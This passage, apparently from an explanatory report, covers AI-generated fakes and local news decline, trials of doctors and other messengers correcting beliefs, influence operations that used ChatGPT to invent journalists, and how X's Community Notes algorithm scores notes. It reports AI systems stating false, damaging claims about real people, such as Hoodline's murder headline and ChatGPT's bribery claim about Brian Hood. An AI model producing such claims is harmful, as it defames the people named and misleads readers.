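The *Baltimore Banner*, a nonprofit local newsroom, covered the story from the start. It could reach the school district and the principal's union, whose leader said the recording was AI-generated. But the union represented the principal, which gave many people reason to discount its statement. Meanwhile, the principal received threats, and police guarded his home.

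The police announced their findings on 25 April, more than three months later. Forensic analysts had found signs of AI, and detectives had traced the email account to the school's athletic director, whom the principal had been investigating over a payment of school money. The athletic director later accepted a conviction for disrupting school operations but did not admit guilt.

Local reporters in Pikesville could quickly find the people involved, but they couldn't establish on their own whether the recording was real. A reporter can check a video of a canal or an airport by going there, but that doesn't work for a recording of a private conversation, and the best evidence may be account records that only the police can demand. Local news was still important, because residents who had heard the recording in January needed to learn in April that it was fake.

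### How much people trust local news

Americans trust local news more than most other news, but the figures depend heavily on the survey question. The highest come from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. It asks people to score news brands they have heard of from 0 to 10 and counts 6 or more as trust. NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands' trust levels* reports that, by this measure, 56% trusted local television news in 2026, down from 59% in 2025, and 53% trusted local newspapers, down from 55%. The BBC came next with 47%.

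*The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), a Media Insight Project survey of 2,101 Americans aged 13 and over, used a stricter measure of trust, which was whether people had "a great deal of confidence" in local news. Pew's fact sheet includes a question on how important local outlets are to a community's well-being, but none on trust.

| Survey | Question about local news | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | How far do you trust this brand, from 0 to 10? | 56% gave local television 6 or more; 53% gave local newspapers 6 or more |
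| Media Insight Project, February 2026 | How much confidence do you have in it? | 17% a great deal; 50% only some; 17% hardly any |
| Media Insight Project, February 2026 | How well does it verify facts? | 24% extremely or very well; 50% somewhat well |
| Pew Research Center, December 2025 | How important is it to the community? | 34% extremely or very important; 47% somewhat |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who gives a station 6 out of 10 could easily say they have "only some" confidence in it. Many people probably trust local news mildly, which may not be enough for them to give up a belief they care about when a local station says it is wrong.

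Local news's lead over national news also shrinks when people are asked which kind of source is best at getting the facts right. In the Media Insight Project survey, 32% chose local outlets, 31% national outlets and 22% independent creators or influencers.

These figures measure trust, not accuracy. Most readers can't check a report about a council meeting they didn't attend, so they judge it by the outlet's familiarity, tone or politics. The Media Insight Project found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust local news, though both could have been reading the same articles. Trust can also change much faster than accuracy is likely to. Trust in CBS News fell from 48% to 38% in a year, which NewscastStudio links partly to controversial management changes.

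Researchers can measure accuracy more directly by asking the people in a story whether it was right. Maier did this with 14 American newspapers in a 2005 study, and the people he asked found at least one error in 61% of local news and feature articles. Many of the errors were minor or matters of judgement, such as a misleading emphasis, and the people quoted may have had their own reasons to complain. Even so, a trusted paper can often be wrong about details. Reporters can also mistake two people repeating the same rumour for two independent sources.

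### Where there is nobody to send

A news desert is an area with little or no professional local news. In 2026, the Medill Local News Initiative found 238 American counties with no locally based source of news, 26 more than a year earlier. Its *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) describes this as the largest annual rise in records going back at least five years. About 5,400 newspapers remain, 40% fewer than in 2004.

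Most of the newspapers that closed were small. Fischer (2026) writes in *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive* that 170 newspapers closed or merged in the past year, up from 148 in the previous report. The ten largest newspaper companies accounted for less than 10% of the closures, while small independent owners accounted for about a third. These are the owners Franklin says lived among their readers. Their costs have risen sharply, with newsprint up about 18% in a year.

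Local news closures in southern Illinois left five counties along a 130-mile stretch with essentially no local journalism. The *Southern Illinoisan*, a regional paper, has three news reporters for an area that the Medill Local News Initiative compares with Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. If a convincing video showed a chemical spill in one of those counties, the paper might have to take one of the three off other work to find out whether it was real.

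Television fills some of the gap. About 65% of Americans at least sometimes get news from a local station, compared with 36% from a local daily paper. But Fischer reports that the country has only 678 separate local commercial television newsrooms, and that ten owners control 75% of them. In 2019, researchers found stations duplicating one another's content in 39% of television markets, so two stations with the same report may count as only one source.

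Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) suggests a much wider shortage, classing 70% of counties as "severely undercovered". The organisation, which campaigns for public support for local news, applies this label to any county with fewer local journalists than average. That definition doesn't justify the label, because most counties can fall below the average, even with adequate coverage, if a minority have many journalists.

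In the summer of 2025, Medill surveyed 1,000 people, half of them in news deserts and half in places with plenty of news. According to beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media*, 51% of the people in news deserts who followed local news daily said they got it from non-journalistic sources, such as social media groups, influencers, friends and family. 42% used social media groups daily, and 41% used local television.

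The 51% figure is easy to overstate. It is based on at most 500 people, so the margin of error is at least four percentage points, and the true figure could be slightly below half. People who get news from friends may also watch television. People outside news deserts rely on friends too. Pew Research Center found that 72% of all Americans at least sometimes get local news from friends, family and neighbours. *UK towns have become 'news deserts'* (Lines, 2022) describes research in seven places that found social media had become the main channel for local news.

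*News Deserts Turning To Alternatives For Local News* (Media Confidential, 2026) describes a survey in which 9% of people in news deserts had spoken with a journalist in the past five years, compared with 22% elsewhere. Trust in local news was 46% in news deserts and 59% in well-covered places. Many people in news deserts also felt that they weren't missing anything essential. They may be right, but it is hard for people to notice stories that nobody has reported.

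### What changes when a newspaper closes

Counties that lose their newspapers are often poorer and more rural than those that keep them, so a simple comparison can't show the effect of a closure. *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) partly addressed this by comparing counties that lost a newspaper with neighbouring counties that did not. After a closure, local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points in the long run, probably because lenders want a higher return when nobody is watching how officials spend the money. Rebuild Local News estimates that the shortage of local news adds $1.1 billion a year to borrowing costs.

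Newspaper closures also affect how people vote. In *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior*, Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway (2018) compared counties that lost a paper with similar ones that kept theirs. After a closure, voters were about 2% less likely to split their votes between parties. One possible reason is that people without local news rely more on national news, which gives them little information about a candidate beyond the candidate's party.

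The same researchers later studied the *Desert Sun* in Palm Springs, California, which dropped national politics from its opinion page for the month of July 2019. Surveys before and after suggested that hostility between the parties grew more slowly there than in Ventura, where the local paper made no such change. This is encouraging, but the study compared only two papers over one month.

None of these three studies measured whether residents came to believe more false claims. American Communities Project's *How Americans Consume News and Bright Spots in the Local Landscape* says that research has associated the decline of local outlets with misinformation, but that association could reflect the poverty or politics of the places that lose papers. A direct test would track belief in specific local rumours in places that lose a paper and in similar places that keep one. The borrowing results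 make it plausible that officials are checked less after closures, but they don't show that residents become easier to fool with a fake video.

### Sites that only look local

Some websites copy the look of a local paper to promote a party or an interest group. Journalists call these "pink slime" sites. The writer who coined the term describes both Democratic and Republican versions in UnHerd. A former operative for a group that supported Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign founded Courier Newsroom, which runs 11 local sites. Another network, Metric Media, claims to publish millions of articles. In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 1,265 sites that posed as local news or had undisclosed political funding, slightly more than the number of daily newspapers left in the United States.

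AI makes it cheaper to fill a fake local news site with plausible articles. The *Ashland Daily Tidings*, a newspaper in Oregon, closed in 2023, and someone else later revived its website. Oregon Public Broadcasting reported in 2024 that the site was publishing AI-written articles under the names of real journalists who had nothing to do with it. Foreign influence campaigns have also invented journalists.

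These sites exploit people's trust in local news in general. A reader who rates their trust in local newspapers 6 out of 10 may trust a site called the *Daily Tidings* just as much, especially if a real paper with that name served the town for over a century. A partisan site can also publish individually accurate articles, so checking a few facts won't necessarily expose it. Readers can ask who owns the site and whether anyone in town has ever met its reporters, but where only 9% of people have recently spoken with any journalist, few will be able to answer the second question.

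Real newsrooms make mistakes with AI too. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which most of the books didn't exist. The paper had bought the section from an outside company, and a freelance writer had used AI without checking the results. As with Curveball, each organisation in the chain seems to have assumed that another had done the checking.

Mistakes about local people can do more damage. In 2024 Hoodline, a network of local sites that uses AI to write articles, published a headline saying that the district attorney of San Mateo County, California, had been charged with murder, when the district attorney had actually charged someone else. Anyone who knew the county's officials would probably have questioned that headline. *The Medill survey 2025* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2025) found that 52% of respondents in the Chicago area were uncomfortable with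 local news produced mostly by AI, though 47% approved of AI in a supporting role.

Chatbots have made similar errors about people who are little known outside their own area. In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, found that ChatGPT was describing him as having gone to prison for bribery that he had actually helped to expose. A newer chatbot that searches the web can avoid such mistakes if it finds an accurate report. But if nobody reported last night's council meeting, the chatbot may rely on a Facebook post or an imitation newspaper instead.

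### How far the replacements reach

Medill identified 287 local news startups between 2022 and 2026 (Medill Local News Initiative, *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report*, 2026). In the past year, 75 new outlets opened, while 170 newspapers closed or merged. Fischer adds that most of the startups serve cities, while closures have hit rural communities hardest. The *Baltimore Banner* shows how much a well-funded nonprofit can do in a large city, but it doesn't help people in a county with no local news outlet.

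Some projects aim to cover news deserts. Southern Illinois Source, a nonprofit that started in October 2026 with a $100,000 grant, plans to use students and freelancers to cover the counties that have lost their papers. The grant might pay for one or two full-time reporters for a year. The project will mainly produce accountability and feature stories, and it would need a different routine to check a video on the evening it appears.

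Public money could support local news in places where a newspaper can't survive commercially, but little has arrived. *America's news deserts grow as more local newspapers close* (Dudley, 2025) reports that proposals to help stalled in Congress and mostly failed in state legislatures. By June 2026, bills to support local newsrooms had advanced in New Jersey and California. Public funding also creates a conflict of interest if officials can cut the funding of the reporters who are supposed to watch them.

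A minimal service of one reporter in each of the 238 counties would cost about $24 million a year, if each reporter costs $100,000 including expenses. That is roughly an eighth of what campaigns spent promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. A single reporter without an editor would still miss a great deal, but could at least drive to the scene and call the sheriff.

Readers are unlikely to cover that cost. Only 12% of Americans paid for local news in the past year, and half of the rest told Pew Research Center that they could find plenty of it for free. Price isn't the only obstacle. Embedded's *social media ate local news* describes a study that offered more than 2,500 people free subscriptions to the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, and fewer than 2% accepted.

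A newsroom can publish a correct finding that few of the people who saw the fake will see. Reporters can post it in the Facebook groups where the fake spread, and young adults seem open to this. *Redefining Local* (Beaudet, Okereke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,012 news users aged 18 to 34. It found that 66% considered local television news trustworthy and 44% preferred to get a station's news through social media. In a WhatsApp group, a reporter needs a member to send in the clip and post the finding back to the group.

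## When do doctors, clergy and other intermediaries change what people believe?

In 1955, the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld described a "two-step flow" in which the mass media mainly reach a minority of attentive people, called opinion leaders, who then influence those around them. The group member who posts a reporter's finding for relatives to read is acting as an opinion leader. Doctors, pastors and health workers could pass on corrections in the same way.

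People might listen to an intermediary because she knows the subject, because she belongs to their group, or because she talks to many people. A popular local doctor may have all three advantages, so researchers couldn't tell from her success which one mattered. A campaign needs to know, because the most knowledgeable person in a town is often not the best connected. Several randomised trials have partly separated the effects of expertise, shared identity and position in the network.

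### People who spread news widely

Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, tested whether people's social position affects how well they spread news in 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. They told three to five households in each village that anyone who rang a free number would win either a mobile phone or some cash. Prizes didn't depend on how many people called, so nobody had a reason to keep the news quiet. In 71 villages they told people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading information, in another 71 they told respected elders, and in the rest they told randomly chosen households.

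Villages averaged 11.7 calls when the news started with the nominated spreaders, 8.1 when it started with random households and 6.9 when it started with elders. Respect alone evidently didn't make the elders good at passing on news. The villages had around a thousand inhabitants, so even the best result was roughly one caller per hundred people.

Villagers can't see their whole social network, so it is surprising that they choose so well. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a simple model. People often hear who gossip came from, and someone who counts how often they hear each name will eventually rank everyone correctly by diffusion centrality. A person's diffusion centrality is the expected number of times that people hear news if it starts with that person, spreads for *T* rounds, and passes between any two contacts with probability *q* in each round.

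Suppose *q* is 0.5 and news travels for two rounds. A woman with six friends who know nobody else scores 6 × 0.5 = 3 in the first round. In the second, her friends can only repeat the news to her, which adds 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. A woman with only four friends spreads news further if each friend has ten contacts, scoring (4 × 0.5) + (40 × 0.25) = 12.

The researchers chose a message that required no trust, because a free call costs nothing even if the offer is false. Banerjee and colleagues ran a second trial in 521 villages in the state of Haryana, using news about immunisation camps for children. To choose volunteers, they asked some villagers to name people whose news reaches many others, some to name people whom "you and many villagers trust", and some to name people who fit both descriptions (*Selecting the Most Effective Nudge*, 2021). The evaluation by 3ie (2020), which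 funds studies of development programmes, reports a significant rise in immunisation when people who were good at spreading news relayed the information, at a cost of about $5 per additional fully immunised child.

These results suggest giving a correction to the people who talk to everyone, even if they have no title. They are worth reaching early because they can also spread a fake clip further than anyone else.

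### Doctors on Facebook

The largest test of medical messengers took place in late 2020, when American health officials were asking people to stay at home for the holidays. In *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021) had doctors and nurses make the same request in 20-second videos recorded on their phones. The videos ran as Facebook advertisements in 820 counties before Thanksgiving, reaching about 12 million users, and in 767 counties before Christmas, reaching about 23 million. The ads went to a random 75% of postcode areas in some counties and a random 25% in others.

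In the three days before each holiday, people in the high-coverage counties cut the distance they travelled by about one percentage point more than people in the low-coverage counties. If the effect grows in proportion to coverage, going from no ads to ads everywhere would have cut travel by about two percentage points. The share of people who left home on the holiday didn't change. Over the following weeks, recorded COVID-19 infections were 3.5% lower in the areas that received ads, with a plausible range from 0.7% to 6.2%.

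The effect is small, but a twenty-second video rarely has any measurable effect on an epidemic. The trial doesn't show that expertise caused the effect, because Breza and colleagues compared places with more and fewer ads, and nobody tested the same script with a non-expert reading it.

Endorsement by medical experts has also failed to change people's minds. In *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2023) sent people a series of messages answering the concerns they had raised about COVID-19 vaccines. Most of the medical experts consulted had endorsed each message. About ten days after the last one, recipients were no more likely than a control group to have had the vaccine or to intend to, and they had no more faith in its benefits. A similar experiment in Italy had more encouraging results. The delay may have made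 the British test harder to pass, since people had less reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### The same man with and without a white coat

*Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand* (Alsan and Eichmeyer, 2024) came closer to isolating the messenger's effect. The study recruited 2,893 Black and White American men without a college education who hadn't yet had that season's flu vaccine. Each man watched a video of about 40 seconds in which an actor recommended the vaccine. In one comparison, 845 Black respondents saw a Black actor read the script in either a white coat with a stethoscope or a plain short-sleeved shirt.

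Respondents thought the man in the shirt was much less qualified to give medical advice and trusted his advice less, rating him 0.54 standard deviations lower. But they remembered more of what he said, and their average stated likelihood of having a COVID-19 vaccine was 52%, compared with 43% for those who saw the white coat. Their intention to have the flu vaccine, the subject of the video, hardly differed.

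In a follow-up survey at least two weeks later, men who had seen the layman were 15 percentage points more likely to report that they or someone in their household had received a flu vaccine. Alsan and Eichmeyer urge caution about this figure because many participants didn't return for the follow-up. Pharmacies also recorded well under 1% of the free vaccine coupons as used, while 15.5% of the men in the follow-up said they had used one. The researchers think pharmacists often billed insurers instead.

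Black respondents gave higher ratings to Black actors in white coats than to White ones, but their intentions to get either vaccine didn't differ significantly. White respondents showed no preference on any of these measures. Two earlier trials of videos by real doctors had inconsistent results. In one, Black viewers looked for slightly more information after hearing from a Black doctor, but in the other the researchers found no such effect.

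Some of the White actors in coats added that the medical community may have broken people's trust in the past. Black respondents liked this message about as much as the standard one from a Black doctor, but again the researchers found no clear increase in vaccination.

The layman in the shirt seemed less educated and less expert than the doctor, so he may have persuaded people because he seemed closer to them in class. His advantage was greatest among men who had never had a flu vaccine, the group a health campaign most needs to persuade. A campaign that relies on surveys of whom people trust could therefore choose the wrong messenger, since these men rated the doctor higher but were, if anything, more willing to follow the layman.

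### Speaking against one's own side

A politician usually has little authority with opponents and an obvious motive to flatter supporters. A statement that harms the politician's own party is more convincing because that motive is missing. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested this on false claims of election fraud in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*.

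In the autumn of 2022, researchers randomly assigned 3,772 Americans to read one of three sets of articles. One set reported that Republican officials and judges had rejected Donald Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Another used material from a federal agency to warn readers about false rumours and explain how officials secure the vote. This approach, called prebunking, gives people accurate information before they encounter a false claim. The third set covered unrelated subjects such as cooking sauces and hiking.

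| Share who said Joe Biden was the rightful winner | All participants | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on unrelated subjects | 71.8% | 32.5% |
| Republicans rejecting the fraud claims | 76.1% | 43.8% |
| Explanation of election security | 75.4% | 38.5% |

The 11-point increase among Republicans is large for a few short articles. When the researchers surveyed the same people again in December and January, they could no longer detect most of the effects of the Republicans' statements. Many participants had dropped out by then, so a smaller effect may have persisted.

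Carey and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,949 Brazilians after the 2022 presidential election. This time, the politicians who accepted the result included a son of Jair Bolsonaro, the defeated president. Their statements raised the share of people confident in the election from 56.6% to 64.2%, about as much as the explanation of election security did. But only the explanation reduced people's estimates of how often fraud had occurred.

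Facts also worked without a warning about rumours. In a third experiment, Republicans who read only facts about election security were about half as likely to believe false statements about elections (19.7% against 41.3%). A newer paper, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), argues that researchers have long underestimated how far facts can change political beliefs.

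If facts can persuade people without a trusted messenger, an intermediary may help most by getting people to pay attention. Carey and colleagues made participants stay on each page for ten seconds and answer a question about it. Outside a study, nobody can require that of a relative who scrolls past a fact-check, but the relative might listen to a friend from church.

### Changed beliefs and changed behaviour

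Most of these trials measured what people believe or what they do, but not both.

| Trial | Beliefs and intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, Karnataka | No measure | 11.7 calls per village, against 8.1 for random households |
| Breza and colleagues | No measure | Slightly less travel and 3.5% fewer infections; as many people left home |
| Panizza and colleagues | No detectable change | No detectable change in vaccination |
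| Alsan and Eichmeyer, layman against doctor | COVID-19 vaccine intention up 8.8 points; flu vaccine intention about the same | Reported household flu vaccination up 15 points |
| Carey and colleagues, United States, Republican sources | Belief that Biden won up 4.3 points | No measure |

Evidence that people changed their behavior doesn't show that they changed their beliefs, or vice versa. Some people who saw the holiday videos may have cancelled a trip because a nurse reminded them of something they already believed. Republicans who accept that Biden won might still vote as before.

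Whether people forward a fake clip can matter more than whether they believe it. If an aunt stops forwarding a video of an airport in ruins because her doctor asked her to, she protects everyone she would have sent it to, even if she still half believes it. None of these trials measured forwarding or used a synthetic clip. None tested clergy either, so the case for pastors and imams as checkers rests on an analogy with health workers and village gossips.

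### What a doctor can do about a clip

The analogy between giving health advice and checking media is weakest on expertise. A doctor who recommends a vaccine draws on years of training, but that training doesn't help her tell whether a video of an airport is real. A pastor's training doesn't help with this either, and most people do little better than chance at recognising good deepfakes by eye.

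Suppose a churchgoer thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or fake, and believes that the pastor is right about such clips 80% of the time. If the pastor says it is real, the churchgoer will become 80% confident that it is. But if the pastor is only guessing, the churchgoer should have stayed at 50%. Two hundred people may make the same mistake after one sermon, and each may then seem to confirm to the others that the clip is real.

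Intermediaries are more useful when the claim falls within their own field. A doctor who sees a video of a famous surgeon recommending a dangerous dose can reject the advice without knowing who made the video. Intermediaries can also help by asking someone else, and then their contacts are more useful than their judgement. If a church in Toronto has a partner congregation in Kingston, for example, its pastor can check a claim about Kingston's airport by ringing somebody who lives near it.

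Doctors also have limited time. Suppose a family doctor has 1,500 patients, and 2% of them send her a doubtful clip each week. If she spends ten minutes on each clip, she will lose five hours a week. She could record one answer for all of them, as Breza's doctors did, but those doctors could prepare for Thanksgiving months in advance, while fake clips usually arrive without notice. A recording also loses much of a personal doctor's value, because patients can't question it and might reasonably wonder whether it is a deepfake. Alsan and Eichmeyer got viewers to accept men as doctors using only a casting agency, some coats and a stethoscope.

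Intermediaries also risk losing trust when they speak up. Carey and colleagues point out that politicians who contradict their own side may lose their supporters' trust, which makes their next correction less effective. A pastor who wrongly calls a genuine clip fake may lose trust in the same way, so he has good reason to say nothing when he is unsure. Medical messengers can provoke hostility too. After the Thanksgiving videos drew some angry political comments, Breza and colleagues removed 60 rural, strongly Republican counties from the Christmas campaign as a precaution, although they found no evidence that the videos had backfired there.

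People may also stop trusting an intermediary who seems to be working for somebody else. A Republican judge's statement about the 2020 election is persuasive because he appears to gain nothing from it, and it would stop being persuasive if voters learned that a Democratic campaign had paid him. Anyone who wants to use intermediaries to deceive people therefore has to hide the connection, sometimes even from the intermediaries.

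### How propagandists use intermediaries

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, told NPR in 2024 that AI made propaganda easier to produce but didn't solve the main problem of distribution. He said that campaign operators would struggle unless they could put their material in front of people "in a way that seems credible" (Michigan Public, 2024). Respected institutions and publications already have audiences, so operators have tried to borrow their credibility.

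Some influence campaigns use experts' names without their knowledge. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute's website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and that none of them had heard of the institute. Most of the campaign's posts got few views. A sceptical reader could also have exposed the deception by emailing one of the experts.

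Two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 were harder to expose. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how operators who appeared to be in Iran invented seven journalists and pitched articles under their names about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

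In both campaigns, OpenAI found that stories the operators placed in established media seemed to reach more people than those they spread through fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The outlets differed in how much they vouched for the writers. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. One of them posted on the American site Daily Kos, in a community section that anyone can join and where staff don't review posts beforehand. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago, an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept.

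The Russian operators also employed real people. They ran the Social Research Center, which they presented as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that someone using the invented name Mia Clark hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI concluded from the available evidence that the staff did not know they were working for a Russian operation.

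The same operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for some other events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are poor evidence of how many schools complied.

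A reporter who visited the Peruvian school could have confirmed that the event was real and still missed that the instructions were forged. Calling a researcher at the research centre would have been just as misleading, because the researcher was a real person who knew the work first-hand and didn't intend to deceive anyone, but didn't know who was paying for it.

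## How does Community Notes get reliable checks from strangers?

Readers don't know who wrote a Community Note, so they can't ask who is paying the author. They have to rely on X's bridging algorithm, which ranks notes higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of them. X publishes the code and the ratings, so researchers know much more about its system than about other platforms' versions.

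### From proposal to display

Suppose someone posts the clip of Kingston's airport on X, and a contributor proposes a note saying that AI generated it, with a link to a news report. She must already have rated other people's notes. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) explains that new contributors can write notes only after their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict.

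Other contributors see the proposed note before the public does. They rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and choose reasons from a list, such as whether it cites good sources or uses neutral language. The algorithm counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0.

X recalculates every note's score each hour, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). If the airport note passes, X holds it back for roughly another 30 to 60 minutes and then shows it under the post. New ratings can still remove it until two weeks after the contributor wrote it, when X normally locks the result.

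Most notes never reach the public. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. Contributors had found 7.9% helpful and 4.0% unhelpful, and the other 88.1% still needed more ratings.

### How the algorithm discounts one-sided support

If X used a simple majority vote, whichever side had more raters would decide which notes appeared. The bridging algorithm avoids this by modelling how each person rates each note:

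predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is how generous rater *u* is compared with other raters.
- iₙ is how helpful note *n* is once the model has accounted for everything else.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, which is positive on one side of a divide and negative on the other.
- fₙ is the note's viewpoint on the same scale.

The last term, fᵤfₙ, is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways.

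The algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, which involve about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. It also penalises large values, and does so five times as heavily for iₙ as for fₙ. It therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can, and counts only the rest as helpfulness.

Some invented notes show the effect. Suppose μ is 0.17, the value the algorithm infers from X's real data, and every rater has average generosity, so iᵤ is 0. Half of all contributors belong to camp A, with a viewpoint of 0.5, and half to camp B, with a viewpoint of −0.5. If a note has a very large number of ratings, its scores are roughly as follows.

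| Who rated the note | Ratings that were "helpful" | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only camp A, all approving | 100% | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 90% camp A, all approving; 10% camp B, all disapproving | 90% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Half from each camp, with 70% of each approving | 70% | 0.53 | 0 |

X normally shows a note only if iₙ is at least 0.40 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5. The note with 70% approval passes both tests, while the notes with 90% and 100% approval fail both. In the first row, the ratings exceed μ by 0.83, but the last term accounts for 0.46 of that (0.5 × 0.92), which leaves 0.37 for helpfulness.

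X also applies other conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. It uses different versions of the model for newer regions and smaller language communities. Since late 2025, an additional model has let X publish some notes with few ratings.

According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the algorithm infers each person's viewpoint only from how they have rated notes, and X limits that viewpoint to a single number to avoid fitting the model to random patterns. In most American data, the number seems to correspond roughly to left and right. But the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), an opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes how contributors elsewhere might divide mainly over a football star or whether they like memes. If they divided over the footballer, the algorithm would reward agreement between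 the player's fans and critics.

Representing each rater's viewpoint with a single number causes more serious trouble in countries with several overlapping divisions. Suppose the majority ethnic group is split between two parties, and the algorithm has learned to tell those parties apart. A misleading note about an ethnic minority could win approval from raters in both parties and appear to have broad support.

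### Why good notes run out of ratings

The penalty on iₙ also makes the number of ratings important. Laprevotte shows that a note's score is approximately

iₙ = r × k/(k + 8.97)

where *k* is the number of ratings, and *r* is the average rating after subtracting the parts due to general tendency, the raters' generosity and shared viewpoint. It is as if every note started with about nine ratings that found it of no help at all.

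The note needs 9 ratings to reach 0.40 if *r* is 0.8, which is close to the most an average group of raters can give. It needs 18 if *r* is 0.6 and 36 if *r* is 0.5. A note with an *r* of 0.4 or less can never reach the threshold.

This protects readers from notes that a handful of friends have approved, but it also means that a favourable rating can disqualify a note. Suppose the airport note has 9 ratings averaging 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.401. A tenth contributor likes the note, but she is generous with most notes, so her adjusted rating is only 0.3. Her rating lowers the score to 0.395, and the note no longer qualifies.

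Laprevotte rebuilt the main part of the algorithm and looked at almost 530,000 notes that were waiting for ratings and had passed every test except the one on iₙ. About a third would have passed that too if they had kept receiving ratings of the same quality. Of the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after their first day, and 69% received none after the third.

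A shortage of willing writers has also been a problem. Indicator reported in 2025 that the share of notes that X published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Of the people who began writing in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who began in the second half of 2024. The researchers compared writers whose first note only just passed with those whose first note only just failed, and found that being published made people about 5% more likely to write another. AI accounts now write many notes, but only people can rate them, so more notes may just lengthen the queue for ratings.

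### Are the notes accurate?

Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Other research has found that even a small crowd can be nearly as accurate as professional fact-checkers if it is politically balanced.

The vaccine result may not apply to breaking news. Scientists had published a great deal about the vaccines, so contributors could look up the answer. Contributors in Ohio and Oregon may not find any published information on the day a hurricane hits Jamaica.

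The bridging algorithm also tests only whether raters have different viewpoints, not whether they have different evidence. A conservative and a liberal who both read the same mistaken article about the airport may both approve a mistaken note, and the algorithm will treat this false corroboration as a particularly good sign.

Contributors also have a reason to guess how others will rate a note. X discards the ratings of people who too often disagree with the final result. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) adds that when a note scores below about −0.05, X may count this against its author and anyone who rated it helpful. These rules discourage careless rating, but they could also discourage a contributor who has good evidence that most people are wrong.

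A note's quality therefore depends heavily on the sources it links to. Stewart and colleagues cite research showing that at least 5% of English-language notes, and 7% of those X publishes, link to professional fact-checkers. Another analysis they cite found that X published 12% of notes that cited a professional fact-check, compared with 8.3% of all notes.

The higher rate doesn't prove that the links persuaded raters. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to settle, and people who cite them may write better notes. Stewart and colleagues conclude that contributors don't rely much on professional fact-checkers overall. But the 5% figure is a minimum for direct reliance, and it leaves out contributors who read a fact-check and then link to the original document.

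Platforms could therefore weaken their own notes by cutting fact-checkers' funding. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations in 2024. After it announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking partnerships, 30% of surveyed organisations expected to publish less and 8% thought they might close. A language with one fact-checking organisation could lose its only professional source.

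### Large effects that add up to little

Notes seem to greatly reduce the spread of misleading posts once they appear. One field study cited by Laprevotte compared each post with a weighted mix of similar posts that had no note, and found that reposts fell by about 46%. Another found that a note reduced spread by 62%. Readers also trust notes more than simple warning labels, largely because notes explain what is wrong with the post.

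Delays limit the effect of these reductions. Published notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, when about 80% of the engagement has usually happened. Suppose a misleading post would have collected 1,000 reposts without a note, and 800 of them come before the note appears. Cutting the other 200 by 46% prevents 92 reposts, or about 9% of the total. A 62% cut would prevent 124, or about 12%.

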